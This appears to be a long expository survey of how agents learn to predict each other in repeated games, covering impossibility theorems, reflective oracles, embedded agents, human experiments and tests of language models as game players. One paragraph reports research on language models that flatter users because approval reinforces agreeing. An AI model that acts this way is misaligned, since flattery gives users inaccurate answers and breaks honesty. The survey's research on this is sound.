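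Agents can forecast each other's play accurately without their policies forming a Nash equilibrium, because they learn only about situations they reach. For example, one agent might cooperate because it fears an endless punishment that the other would never carry out, and it will not discover its mistake while it cooperates. However, there is a Nash equilibrium with the same path of play. It keeps each agent's policy on the path, but replaces what the agent would do after a deviation with what the other agent believes it would do. Each agent is best-responding to these new policies because it was already best-responding to those beliefs.

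### Beliefs that exclude the best response to them

The grain-of-truth condition is difficult to meet without assuming that the agents already know roughly what to expect. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives the example of two agents who each believe that the other shows heads with some fixed probability in every round, and who try to learn that probability. In matching pennies, each then picks the side that does better against the other's past choices. That pick is definite in each round but changes as those choices accumulate, so neither agent has a fixed probability of showing heads. Nachbar remarks that it is as if each were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

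Suppose agent A wins if the coins match, and each agent starts as if it had already seen half a head from the other. A then shows heads once, tails 5 times, heads 9 times and tails 13 times, with each later run also four rounds longer than the last. After 4,950 rounds, A has shown heads 49 percent of the time, and its last 197 choices were all tails. B's forecast of the probability that A shows heads has settled close to 0.5, although the actual probability in any round is 0 or 1. An onlooker who always expected A to repeat its last choice would have been wrong only 49 times.

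Nachbar's theorem generalises this example. It gives each agent a set of policies, which are roughly those that its opponent considers possible, and asks for three properties:

- **Learnability.** Whichever policies in the two sets the agents follow, their forecasts of the next round become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds.
- **Consistency.** Each agent's set contains a policy that is as close as one likes to a best response to its beliefs, in every situation that it thinks it could reach.
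- **Diversity.** If a set contains a policy that randomises, it also contains a definite policy that uses only actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed minimum probability. And if one agent's set contains a definite policy, then for any rule that translates its actions into the other agent's actions, the other's set contains a definite policy that plays the translated actions in almost every round.

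The diversity condition holds for many natural sets of policies, such as all policies that depend only on the last k rounds, or all policies that a computer program can carry out.

In a large class of games, no beliefs make all three properties hold. If neither agent has an action that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does, the properties conflict when the agents care little enough about the future. They conflict however much the agents discount the future if each agent's *minmax* payoff is higher than the most it can guarantee without randomizing. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff an opponent can force on an agent that knows the opponent's probabilities. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, the minmax payoff is 0, because the opponent can do no better than toss a fair coin, while an agent that doesn't randomize can guarantee only −1.

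Matching pennies also shows how the proof works. For any definite policy in A's set, diversity ensures that B's set contains the policy that almost always shows the opposite side. If B followed it, A would lose nearly every round, and by learnability A would come to foresee this. A could then do better by tossing a coin, so its policy was not a best response. Nachbar calls B's policy the *evil twin* of A's. Since every definite policy has one, none can satisfy consistency. Random policies cannot satisfy it either, because if one were nearly optimal, the definite version that diversity requires would be too.

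*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) had already shown that, under a similar condition, each agent picks a policy that its opponent was certain it would not pick. The later theorem also covers agents that both randomise and only approximately optimise, so small departures from perfect rationality do not remove the conflict.

These results do not contradict Kalai and Lehrer. If each agent is certain from the start of the other's equilibrium policy, learnability and consistency both hold, and only diversity fails. The theorem shows that agents need some of this advance coordination to learn the rest. How serious this limit is depends on whether diversity is a reasonable requirement, and Nachbar concedes that it may be too strong because it ignores payoffs. A cautious agent might sensibly ignore a policy that no opponent would have any reason to follow.

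### Private payoffs and exact indifference

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, put no restrictions on the agents' initial beliefs but make the payoffs private. They start from a two-agent game, such as matching pennies, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small, independent random amount drawn from a continuous range. Each agent learns only its own payoffs, which stay fixed throughout play. The agents are perfectly rational, may be patient or impatient, and forecast from the actions they have seen.

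If the random additions to the payoffs have a small enough range, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one agent never learns to predict the other and that play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. In this theorem, an agent learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts goes to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. A weaker result holds for any finite game with normally distributed additions to the payoffs. For almost all payoffs, failure then has a positive probability but is not certain.

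The argument is simplest for agents that care only about the current round. Suppose A gets 1.03 when both coins show heads, and otherwise the usual 1 or −1. If A forecasts that B will show heads with probability q, the advantage of heads over tails is

(1.03q − (1 − q)) − (−q + (1 − q)) = 4.03q − 2

A is indifferent only if q is exactly 2/4.03, or about 0.4963. It always shows heads at a forecast of 0.497 and tails at 0.496.

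A's forecast depends on its initial beliefs and on the history. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, so there are at most about a million possible forecasts. But A's payoffs come from a continuous range, so the chance that any of these forecasts makes it exactly indifferent between its actions is zero. The same is true after any number of rounds, so both agents take definite actions. If both also forecast well, each would know what the other was about to do, and the one about to lose would switch, so at least one of them must be forecasting badly.

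The full proof is longer because patient agents could use more complicated policies. If both agents forecast well, neither can expect to earn much more than zero, because the payoffs sum to nearly zero and each agent can secure about zero by tossing a coin. But an agent that could predict its opponent's action with certainty would expect to earn more. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, which requires each to be indifferent between its actions throughout. Foster and Young show that almost no payoffs allow this.

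An agent that is close to indifferent is hard to predict, because its choice depends on tiny differences in its payoffs and beliefs. Noise in the agent's decisions makes prediction easier. If A follows the logit response with λ = 1, moving A's forecast from 0.496 to 0.497 changes its probability of showing heads only from 0.4997 to 0.5007, so a small error about A's beliefs causes only a small error about its behaviour. The theorem also requires private payoffs that never change. If new private shocks arrived in every round, the agent's next action would be random even to someone who knew its policy, and a forecaster would have to learn only the probabilities.

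The agents themselves fail to predict the particular opponent they face, but Foster and Young point out that average behaviour can still look regular to an outsider. In matching pennies, agents that best-respond to each other's past frequencies, like A and B with their lengthening runs, approach the equilibrium frequencies in the long run. Foster and Young also consider agents whose beliefs correctly account for everything that past actions reveal about possible payoffs. James Jordan proved in 1993 that such beliefs converge to an equilibrium. These agents' forecasts are right on average over the opponents they might face, but wrong for almost every individual opponent.

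### Accuracy only where play goes

Forecasts need to be accurate only in situations that the agents reach. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, uses this to weaken Nachbar's learnability condition. Nachbar requires accurate forecasts whichever policies the agents follow from the two sets, whereas Norman requires them only when those policies are approximately best responses to the agents' beliefs. He proves that this weaker condition, together with consistency, is enough for play to approach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

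The change matters because an evil twin often harms itself. Suppose two agents each score a point when they send the same symbol. The evil twin of "always send 0" is "always send 1", and an agent that followed it would also score nothing. An optimising opponent that had learned to forecast would not do this forever, so an agent does not need to be able to learn such a path.

Norman identifies the games in which the conflict remains by recalculating what an agent can get from a definite action, assuming this time that the opponent replies with a best response of its own:

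Φ\*ᵢ = the maximum over aᵢ of [ the minimum of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) over the opponent's best responses a₋ᵢ to aᵢ ]

A game belongs to the class *MM\** if this value is below the minmax payoff for every agent.

| Game | Best definite action, hostile opponent | Best definite action, opponent best-responds (Φ\*) | Minmax payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sending the same symbol | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
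| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The symbol game falls under Nachbar's theorem, because 0 is below 0.5, but it is outside MM\*. Matching pennies is in MM\* because the evil twin profits from its behaviour. Norman proves that the conflict persists in MM\* games if the agents are impatient enough. If every nearly optimal policy in the sets always gives every action a positive probability, the conflict persists at every discount factor in all games covered by the second part of Nachbar's theorem.

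The positive results outside MM\* still rely on strong assumptions. In one of Norman's examples, two agents play a coordination game like the symbol game, and each begins with a uniform belief over all policies that remember up to a fixed number of rounds. If that number is large enough, the set contains nearly optimal policies that the agents can learn to predict and that lead them to settle on the same action. But the agents must know the limit on memory. If they knew only that memory was finite, an opponent's policy could keep producing new behaviour forever, and the proof would fail. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends Kalai and Lehrer's argument to language-model agents, assuming both a grain of truth and a game outside MM\*.

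### Reflective oracles

Another approach is to construct a set of policies large enough to contain the best responses to beliefs about the policies in it. If each agent simply ran the other's program, the endless regress would return and neither program would finish.

Leike and colleagues avoid this with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. An agent asks whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability equals p exactly. The program may itself consult the oracle. For example, it could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle must answer yes or no with equal probability, and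 the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half.

The same device gives agents a way to act when they are indifferent. To compare two actions, an agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ (expected payoff of the first action − expected payoff of the second)

with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. If one action is better, the oracle identifies it. If they are equally good, the oracle may pick at random, and either choice is a best response. In matching pennies, this random choice can supply the fair coin tosses that the equilibrium requires.

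The set of policies that programs can carry out with the oracle's help includes every policy that ordinary programs can carry out. It also includes best responses to beliefs that cover the whole set, so agents with such beliefs have a grain of truth. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note that the 2016 paper did not fully prove that this satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, and they prove it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. In any repeated game whose payoffs a program can compute, agents of this kind eventually play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

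The construction satisfies learnability and consistency even in matching pennies, so by Nachbar's theorem it must violate diversity. Wyeth and colleagues note that the set of policies may leave out deterministic versions of the best responses. An agent's policy may choose at random when two actions tie, and there may be no program with access to the oracle that can carry out a deterministic version. The construction is also consistent with Foster and Young's theorem, which allows exceptions with zero probability. The numbers that a program can compute to any accuracy are such an exception, because a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them.

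An agent that doesn't know which game it is playing may avoid an action because it believes the action could cause a permanent loss. If it always best-responds to its beliefs, it may never discover that the action is safe. Leike and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws one possibility at random from its belief, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Agents that do this explore enough for their play to approach an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even one they don't know. Two such agents may still not end up cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since defecting for ever is also an equilibrium (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016).

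These agents are ideals because no program can compute a reflective oracle. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, but it cannot detect when they have settled. The agents must also all use the same oracle. Many oracles satisfy the definition, and the choice of oracle determines how every tie in every game is resolved. The shared oracle now provides much of the coordination that Nachbar found hidden in the agents' beliefs.

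### Agents that also predict themselves

In all of these models, an agent has beliefs about the others and chooses its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead studies *embedded Bayesian agents*, which hold beliefs about a whole universe that includes themselves, and so predict their own actions too. If such an agent believes that another agent resembles it, perhaps because both are copies of one AI model, its own action becomes evidence about what the other will do.

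This changes the definition of a best response. Let P(b) be the probability the agent gives to the other's action b, and let P(b | a) be that probability given that its own action is a. Then

- an ordinary agent picks the action a that maximises Σ_b P(b) u(a, b);
- an embedded agent picks the action a that maximises Σ_b P(b | a) u(a, b).

In the prisoner's dilemma above, an ordinary agent that expects cooperation with probability c gets 3c from cooperating and 1 + 4c from defecting, so it always defects. An embedded agent might instead believe that the other agent will make the same choice it does with probability r. It then expects 3r from cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r from defecting, so it cooperates if r is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Against an exact copy, r is 1, so it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

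Philosophers have long disputed whether this is rational. Evidential decision theorists accept the second formula. Causal decision theorists reject it, because choosing to cooperate does not cause the copy to cooperate, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view, arguing that an agent which is part of the world should use what its own behaviour reveals about similar agents. Their mathematics describes what such agents would do, so it holds whichever view is right.

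Kalai and Lehrer's result has a counterpart for embedded agents. If the agents have a grain of truth, their predictions converge to the truth and their play approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, where each policy is an approximate best response, in the evidential sense, to the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the agents are. Two copies of an agent can cooperate in such an equilibrium, although mutual cooperation is never a Nash equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma. An observer who knew that two agents predict each other perfectly would therefore still need to know how they reason about their own choices to predict what they do.

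The equilibrium is subjective because some of the beliefs that support it are never tested. An agent that always cooperates never observes what its copy would do if the agent itself defected, so it could be wrong about this forever. In their idealised version, Meulemans and colleagues start the agent with a belief that favours simple universes, and therefore universes with similar agents, because a short program can describe two agents more easily if they share most of their code. No program can compute this belief exactly, because it covers every computable universe and uses a reflective oracle to obtain the grain of truth.

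### Best responses to a wrong model

Real agents usually have a limited range of models, and the truth may not be among them. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced *Berk-Nash equilibrium* in 2016 to describe where such agents end up. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, set out the definition for one agent. Let Q(· | a) be the actual distribution of consequences after action a, and let Q_θ(· | a) be the distribution according to model θ. An agent with policy π generates data from its own actions, and the models that fit these data best are

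Θ\*(π) = the values of θ that minimise Σₐ π(a) D(Q(· | a) ‖ Q_θ(· | a))

where D is again relative entropy. The policy is an equilibrium if each action it uses is a best response to some belief over the models in Θ\*(π). With a grain of truth, the smallest possible value of the sum is zero. Here it may stay above zero however much data the agent collects. Bayes' rule still leads the agent to the best model it has, and since the data depend on its actions, a mistaken belief and the actions it leads to can keep each other in place.

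Xu and colleagues apply this to language models that flatter their users. If an agent cannot represent the difference between approval and accuracy, the approval it gets for agreeing with users supports its belief that agreeing is correct. They also use Esponda and Pouzo's later extension, which covers behaviour that never settles because the agent moves between several actions, each justified by beliefs that the others produce.

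The shared server provides an example with many agents. Suppose the urgent share starts at 0.7 and the agents are patient, with γ = 0.9. They all see the traffic after every round but assume it varies randomly around a fixed average. Their estimate of that average settles at 0.5, where only urgent agents expect to gain by sending. Traffic therefore keeps alternating between 0.7 and 0.3, and its average stays at 0.5.

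The agents who send in the crowded rounds expect a payoff of 1 each time and get 0.2. More data only makes them more confident in the average, because none of their models allows for alternation. If they continue as they are, each will earn about 1.05 in discounted payoffs. An agent that recognised the pattern and switched to the quiet rounds would earn about 8.5.

If these agents understood the traffic, the cycle would break down at any γ above one ninth. An observer who saw the cycle continue and assumed the agents' beliefs were correct would conclude that the agents cared almost nothing about the future.

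## Experiments with people

The theorems on prediction assume that agents best-respond to their beliefs. Experimenters can test this assumption on people because they set the payoffs and therefore know which action is best against any behaviour of the others.

Most such experiments use only a few games. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) used 2,416, counting each of 1,208 games once from each player's side. In every game, two people each choose between two actions, for payoffs of 1 to 50 points. The researchers recruited 4,900 people in the United States, and 4,673 finished. Those who finished each played 20 games, with a new anonymous opponent every time. They made 93,460 decisions in total, or about 39 for each of the 2,416 games. Nobody learned the result of any game before the end of the session, so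 the data show how people play a game they are seeing for the first time.

The paper illustrates the set-up with this game, in which the first number in each cell is the person's payoff and the second is the opponent's.

| | Opponent picks C | Opponent picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Person picks A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| Person picks B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

Someone who assumes the opponent is equally likely to choose C or D expects 23.5 from A and 24.5 from B. Someone who also looks at the opponent's payoffs will notice that C is never worse for the opponent than D, and is much better if the person picks A. Against C, B yields 34 and A only 17. Both approaches favour B, but a person who follows the first could easily choose A because the expected payoffs are so close.

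### How much of people's behaviour each theory predicts

Each theory had to predict the share of people choosing A in games that the researchers had held back when fitting it. For comparison, they trained a neural network that receives only the eight payoffs and contains no theory of how people reason. A theory's *completeness* is the share of the network's improvement over guessing 50 percent every time that the theory achieves:

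completeness = (error of guessing − error of theory) / (error of guessing − error of network)

The average squared error was 0.0875 for guessing and 0.0073 for the network. With about 39 decisions per game, even a forecaster who knew every true probability would have an error of about 0.004 by chance, so the network has little room to improve.

| Theory | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
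| One step of reasoning, noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Two steps, noise, beliefs about the opponent's noise, and risk aversion | 86% |
| The same, with both noise levels varying by game | 96% |
| The same, with the mix of reasoning steps also varying by game | 97% |

These scores average the result for squared error with a similar one for R², a measure of how closely predictions rise and fall with the actual shares. The score for Nash equilibrium uses R² alone. In their 2024 preprint, Zhu and colleagues report its squared error as 0.1625, nearly double that of guessing. All the games have an equilibrium in which each player takes one action with certainty, so Nash equilibrium often predicts that everyone will choose the same way. If 75 percent of people choose the predicted action, a prediction of 100 percent is as far off as a guess of 50 percent. If between 50 and 75 percent do, the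 equilibrium prediction is further off than the guess, even though it correctly identifies the more popular action.

The one-step model assumes that people ignore their opponent's payoffs, believe the opponent is equally likely to choose each action, dislike risk, and choose by a logit response. Its score of 82 percent is good evidence that people respond to their own payoffs, but weak evidence that they think about anyone else's. The data also do not show how deeply people reason, because two steps of reasoning, three steps and quantal response equilibrium all score between 86 and 87 percent when risk aversion and separate beliefs about the opponent's noise are included.

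The largest remaining gain comes from letting precision depend on the game. In the models that score 96 and 97 percent, a neural network takes the payoffs as input and sets the noise, which allows for people being precise in one game and noisy in another. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty. People were more precise when some equilibrium gave both sides their highest possible payoffs. They were noisier when payoffs varied widely, when reaching the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, and when each action was better in one column and worse in the other.

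The researchers combined these features into an index of difficulty and tested it on 1,008 new people and 500 new games. People took longer over games with a higher index (a correlation of 0.23) and were less sure of their choices (0.24). These correlations are small. The index accounted for about 6 percent of the variation between games in how sure people felt, compared with a third of the variation in estimated noise in the main experiment.

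The difficulty seems to lie more in working out one's own best action than in guessing how reliable the opponent is. Completeness was 94 percent when the model let only people's own noise vary by game, and 74 percent when it let only their beliefs about the opponent's noise vary. But the model in which neither varies reached 86 percent. A flexible model should do at least as well as a simpler one it contains, so part of the gap probably comes from problems in fitting it.

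The design leaves several parts of the standard model untested. Participants got no feedback, so they could not learn, and equilibrium may describe experienced people better than beginners. Nobody had private information, since both sides saw all the payoffs. The researchers left out games such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium is random. They analysed the share of people who chose each action, not individual behaviour, and each person played each game only once, so the data cannot separate random choice from lasting differences between people. The stakes were also tiny. Only one game in 20 counted, at a cent a point, so an action ten points better was worth only half a cent more on average.

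### Steps of reasoning

The idea of counting steps comes from guessing games. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people to name a number from 0 to 100. The person closest to p times the group's average won 20 marks, about $13. If p is below 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to say 0, because at any higher number somebody could gain by naming a lower one.

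In the first round, the average choice was 27 with p = 1/2 and 37 with p = 2/3, and nobody chose 0. Choices clustered in a way that suggests *level-k reasoning*. A level-0 person picks at random, for an average of 50. A level-1 person best-responds to level 0 by choosing 50p, a level-2 person best-responds to level 1 by choosing 50p², and so on. With p = 2/3, level 1 chooses 33 and level 2 chooses 22. Almost half the choices were close to level 1 or level 2, and no more than 10 percent were at level 3 or above.

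The best number to name was about 25 with p = 2/3 and 13.5 with p = 1/2, both close to level 2. Someone who named the equilibrium number would have lost. Many people were therefore close to a best response to the actual crowd, even though the crowd was far from equilibrium.

Nagel's groups played four rounds and heard the results after each. Their choices moved toward equilibrium, and by the fourth round with p = 1/2, more than half were below 1. The most common depth of reasoning was still two steps when Nagel measured each choice from the previous round's average. People seem to have got closer to equilibrium mostly by learning from their own results. After a round they had not won, about 73 percent changed their approach in the direction that would have served them better.

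Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each person reckon with a mixture of shallower thinkers. A person at step k believes that everyone else is at some step from 0 to k − 1, and knows the relative sizes of those groups. The share of people at step k follows a Poisson distribution with average τ:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

At τ = 1.5, about 22 percent of people are at step 0, 33 percent at step 1, 25 percent at step 2 and 19 percent at higher steps. In the guessing game with p = 2/3, a two-step thinker believes that 40 percent of the others guess 50 on average and 60 percent guess 33. The overall average is then 40, so this person guesses 27, rather than the 22 that level-k reasoning would give.

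In 24 sets of guessing-game data, typical estimates of τ were between 1.3 and 1.6, but the estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives and 3.7 for game theorists. In one comparison, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimate. τ therefore depends on the players and the stakes, and an estimate from one group may not fit another.

People can find their own best action and still misjudge others. In a game Camerer and colleagues take from an earlier experiment, one player has an action that is best whatever the other does, and 92 percent of people in that role chose it. Their opponents should have foreseen this and picked the action that yields 66 against it. But 36 percent picked one that yields 31, though it has the higher average payoff if the first player chooses at random. The cognitive hierarchy model attributes this mistake to one-step thinkers and predicts that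 45 percent will make it.

The next table compares typical errors across the paper's data sets, converted from its mean squared deviations into percentage points.

| Games | Nash equilibrium | Cognitive hierarchy, τ from the same data | Cognitive hierarchy, τ from other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sets of matrix games | 30 to 45 | 10 to 18 | 15 to 20 |
| 22 games with a random equilibrium | 20 | 13 | 15 |
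| Market-entry games | 7 | 2 | 7 |

Nash equilibrium does worst in games where it predicts definite actions, such as those of Zhu and colleagues. In those games, the cognitive hierarchy model keeps most of its advantage over Nash equilibrium when τ is estimated from other experiments. But the model clearly fails in three of the matrix games, where many people chose an equilibrium action that no number of thinking steps would reach. Camerer and colleagues left these three games out when they estimated a common τ.

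A person playing the games who best-responded to the cognitive hierarchy's forecasts, with τ estimated from other data, would have gained between 17 and 71 percent of the extra earnings available to someone who knew how everybody would play. With Nash forecasts, the range was −4 to 39 percent.

### Market entry: accurate totals, different individuals

A market-entry game resembles the shared server. Each person decides whether to enter a market, and entering pays well only if few others do. In the version that Camerer and colleagues analysed, 12 people faced a demand d of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Entrants earned 1 if no more than d people entered and 0 otherwise, and staying out paid 0.5. The number of entrants rose with demand, close to the equilibrium prediction, although people could not communicate. Daniel Kahneman wrote of similar results that to a psychologist "it looks like magic". The typical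 error of 7 percentage points is less than one person in 12, but too many people entered when demand was low and too few when it was high.

The cognitive hierarchy model produces nearly correct totals even though nearly everyone in it has wrong beliefs about the others. Suppose, for example, that demand is 40 percent of a large population and τ is 1.5.

1. People at step 0 enter half the time.
2. One-step thinkers expect half the population to enter, which is too many, so they stay out.
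3. Two-step thinkers expect a mixture of these two groups, of whom only 20 percent enter, so they all go in.
4. Entry among people up to step 2 is now 45 percent, so three-step thinkers stay out.
5. Four-step thinkers expect 39 percent to enter, so they go in, and the few remaining people make little difference.

Total entry is 41 percent, but nobody enters with probability 0.4. Most people make a fixed choice that depends on how many steps of reasoning they take. The pattern in the errors also comes from the step-0 thinkers, because half of them enter regardless of demand.

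Larger groups show the same contrast. In *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995) had groups of 20 people repeatedly decide whether to enter markets of known capacity. Total entries quickly became coordinated, while individuals followed considerably different policies. In *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* (1998), Rapoport, Seale and colleagues reported that substantial differences between individuals did not diminish with practice.

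An accurate prediction of the total number of entrants is compatible with many equilibria. Suppose entering pays the same as staying out when the number of entrants equals the capacity, and less with every further entrant. With 20 people and a capacity of 8, one equilibrium has everyone enter with probability 7/19, for an average of 7.4 entrants. In more than 200,000 others, 7 or 8 particular people always enter and the rest never do. A forecaster who needs only the total can ignore which equilibrium people are playing. For forecasting one person, the lasting differences between people are evidence against assigning everyone the same random policy, and that person's past choices may be more useful than the equilibrium.

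### Private information and the winner's curse

When people hold private information, a best response may require working out what others' actions reveal. Doron Sonsino, Ido Erev and Sharon Gilat devised a betting game that tests whether people do this, and Camerer and colleagues report first-round results from a later run by Ylva Søvik. One of four equally likely states is drawn at random. Two people receive different clues about it and decide separately whether to bet. If both bet, person 2 pays person 1 the amount in the first row below, where a negative amount means that person 1 pays person 2. Otherwise, neither pays anything.

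| State | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's payoff if both bet | 32 | −28 | 20 | −16 |
| Person 1's clue | A or B | A or B | C or D | C or D |
| Person 1 bets | 77% | 77% | 53% | 53% |
| Person 2's clue | A | B or C | B or C | D |
| Person 2 bets | 0% | 83% | 83% | 100% |

In equilibrium, the two people never both bet. Person 2 would be foolish to bet in state A, so person 1 can only lose by betting when he or she knows that the state is A or B. Person 2 can foresee this, so he or she should not bet when the state is B or C. Person 1 should then not bet when the state is C or D.

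Most people did bet, but the results suggest that only one kind of bet was a serious mistake. Given how others behaved, person 1 lost 11.6 on average by betting with the clue "A or B". Because so many people made this mistake, person 2 gained 5.5 by betting with the clue "B or C", and person 1 roughly broke even by betting with the clue "C or D". Much of the betting that equilibrium rules out was therefore a reasonable response to other people's errors.

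Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin described this kind of mistake in 2005 as *cursed equilibrium*. Let σ(a | t) be the probability that the others choose a when their private state is t, and let σ̄(a) be its average over the private states that an agent considers possible. A cursed agent best-responds as if the others chose a with probability

χ σ̄(a) + (1 − χ) σ(a | t)

At χ = 0, the agent draws the correct inference and the equilibrium is the usual one for games with private information. At χ = 1, the agent knows how often others act but ignores any link between what they do and what they know. A fully cursed person 1 with the clue "A or B" thinks that person 2 is equally likely to bet in both states, and so expects to win 32 and lose 28 equally often. Betting looks worthwhile to person 1 only if χ is above 14/15, so a slight tendency to neglect others' information could not explain the 77 percent.

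The best-known consequence is the *winner's curse*, in which the winning bidder for something of uncertain value pays too much. The winner tends to be someone who overestimated the value most, and a cursed bidder does not allow for this. The same error affects someone buying a company from an owner who knows its value. Suppose the company's value to the owner is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and it is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner accepts an offer of b only if the company is worth no more than b to the owner. When the owner accepts, the company is worth 0.5b to the owner on average and 0.75b to the buyer, so every positive offer loses money on average and the best offer is 0.

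A fully cursed buyer knows that higher offers succeed more often but expects any company to be worth the overall average of 75. This buyer maximises (b/100)(75 − b), so they offer 37.5 and expect to gain 14, but the offer loses 3.5 on average. A buyer with χ = 0.5 still offers 30.

One-step thinkers would also bet with the clue "A or B", because they believe that others bet at random. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, applies level-k models to betting and auctions of this kind. In the betting game, the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 correctly predicts a lot of betting, but it wrongly predicts that person 1 will bet less often with "A or B" (46 percent) than with "C or D" (89 percent). The actual rates were 77 and 53 percent.

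Cursedness would cause no problems on the shared server, where an agent needs to know only the average rate of sending. The standard model is less reliable when people have to learn about a hidden state from one another's actions, as in auctions. An analyst who assumes that they draw every available inference will overestimate what they know.

### Whether quantal response could fail a test

Most of these successful models include noisy choice. In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey fitted quantal response equilibrium to several earlier experiments, choosing the λ that made the observed choices most likely. Other researchers did the same for auctions, bargaining and coordination games, and often found that the model fitted much better than Nash equilibrium. Some improvement was certain, because Nash equilibrium is a limiting case of the model and fitting λ adds a free parameter.

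Haile and colleagues objected that quantal response can fit any behaviour in a single game. Their objection holds even if the shocks must be independent across actions, or must have the same distribution for every action. The model rules out some behaviour only if both restrictions apply.

Even the logit form, which satisfies both, can be a weak test. Haile and colleagues point to a game in McKelvey and Palfrey's paper where each person has three actions. Unless λ is very low, the logit model predicts that people will almost never choose one of the three. By adjusting λ, a researcher can match nearly any split between the other two, provided the equilibrium action gets at least half. A good fit in this game shows only that people avoid a bad action and choose the equilibrium action at least as often as the remaining one.

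Goeree and colleagues replied in 2005 by restricting the response itself instead of the shocks. They require that

- every action has a positive probability;
- probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs;
- an action becomes more likely if its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same;
- an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff.

Researchers can test the last condition with a single game, but testing the third requires comparing games. Haile and colleagues derive a broader test that applies when the shocks keep the same distribution as payoffs change. They rank the actions by the rise in expected payoff, largest first. The probability of the first action must not fall, nor must the combined probability of the first two, and so on down the list.

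These restrictions make the theory testable, and some versions of it have failed the tests. Haile and colleagues cite one experiment in which a single distribution of shocks explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs. But they also cite a formal test that rejected a fixed distribution, and a study of two-action games in which the two sides needed different values of λ. Camerer and colleagues found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly from one game to another.

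The results of Zhu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Quantal response equilibrium with one λ for all their games reaches a completeness of 76.5 percent. It reaches 95 percent when the model adds risk aversion and lets both people's own noise and their beliefs about others' noise vary by game. Letting noise vary by game would normally invite Haile's objection, because in a two-action game some λ will match any split of choices in which the majority chooses the better action. But the neural network had to set the noise from the payoffs alone, in games it had not seen. When the researchers trained these models on the main experiment and tested them on the 500 new games with new people, the errors were no larger than before. The noise therefore follows a pattern that carries over to new games of the same kind, although the neural network needed about two thousand games to learn it.

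## Experiments with language models as decision-makers in games

An experimenter can give a language model the same decision hundreds of times without one run affecting the next. With 200 fresh runs from one prompt, the observed frequency of an action has a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points. Nobody can measure a person's policy this directly, because people remember earlier trials. But the measured frequency applies only to that prompt. To predict what a language-model agent does when the payoffs, the opponent or the wording changes, researchers need a theory of its policy, and most have started with theories developed for people.

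### A correlated version of quantal response

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected 201,600 decisions from six OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the "mini" version of each. They used twelve games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had run with people. In every game, two agents each choose between two actions, and in equilibrium both must randomise. Each request gave the payoffs and asked for one choice, with no history, shared signal or information about which model was the other player.

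The paper compares logit quantal response with a new theory based on *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a joint distribution ρ and privately tells each agent its own part, much as a traffic light tells one road to go and the other to stop. No agent can expect to gain by disobeying. Zhao and colleagues allow a limited gain. For every agent i, recommended action aᵢ and alternative a′ᵢ, they require

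Σ ρ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ γᵢ(aᵢ)

where the sum runs over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ. The left side is the expected gain from switching, weighted by how often the mediator recommends aᵢ. The limit γᵢ(aᵢ) is called the *slack*. Many distributions usually meet these conditions, and the theory picks the most spread-out one, which maximises −Σ ρ(a) ln ρ(a). There is always exactly one. If the slacks are large enough, it makes every combination of actions equally likely.

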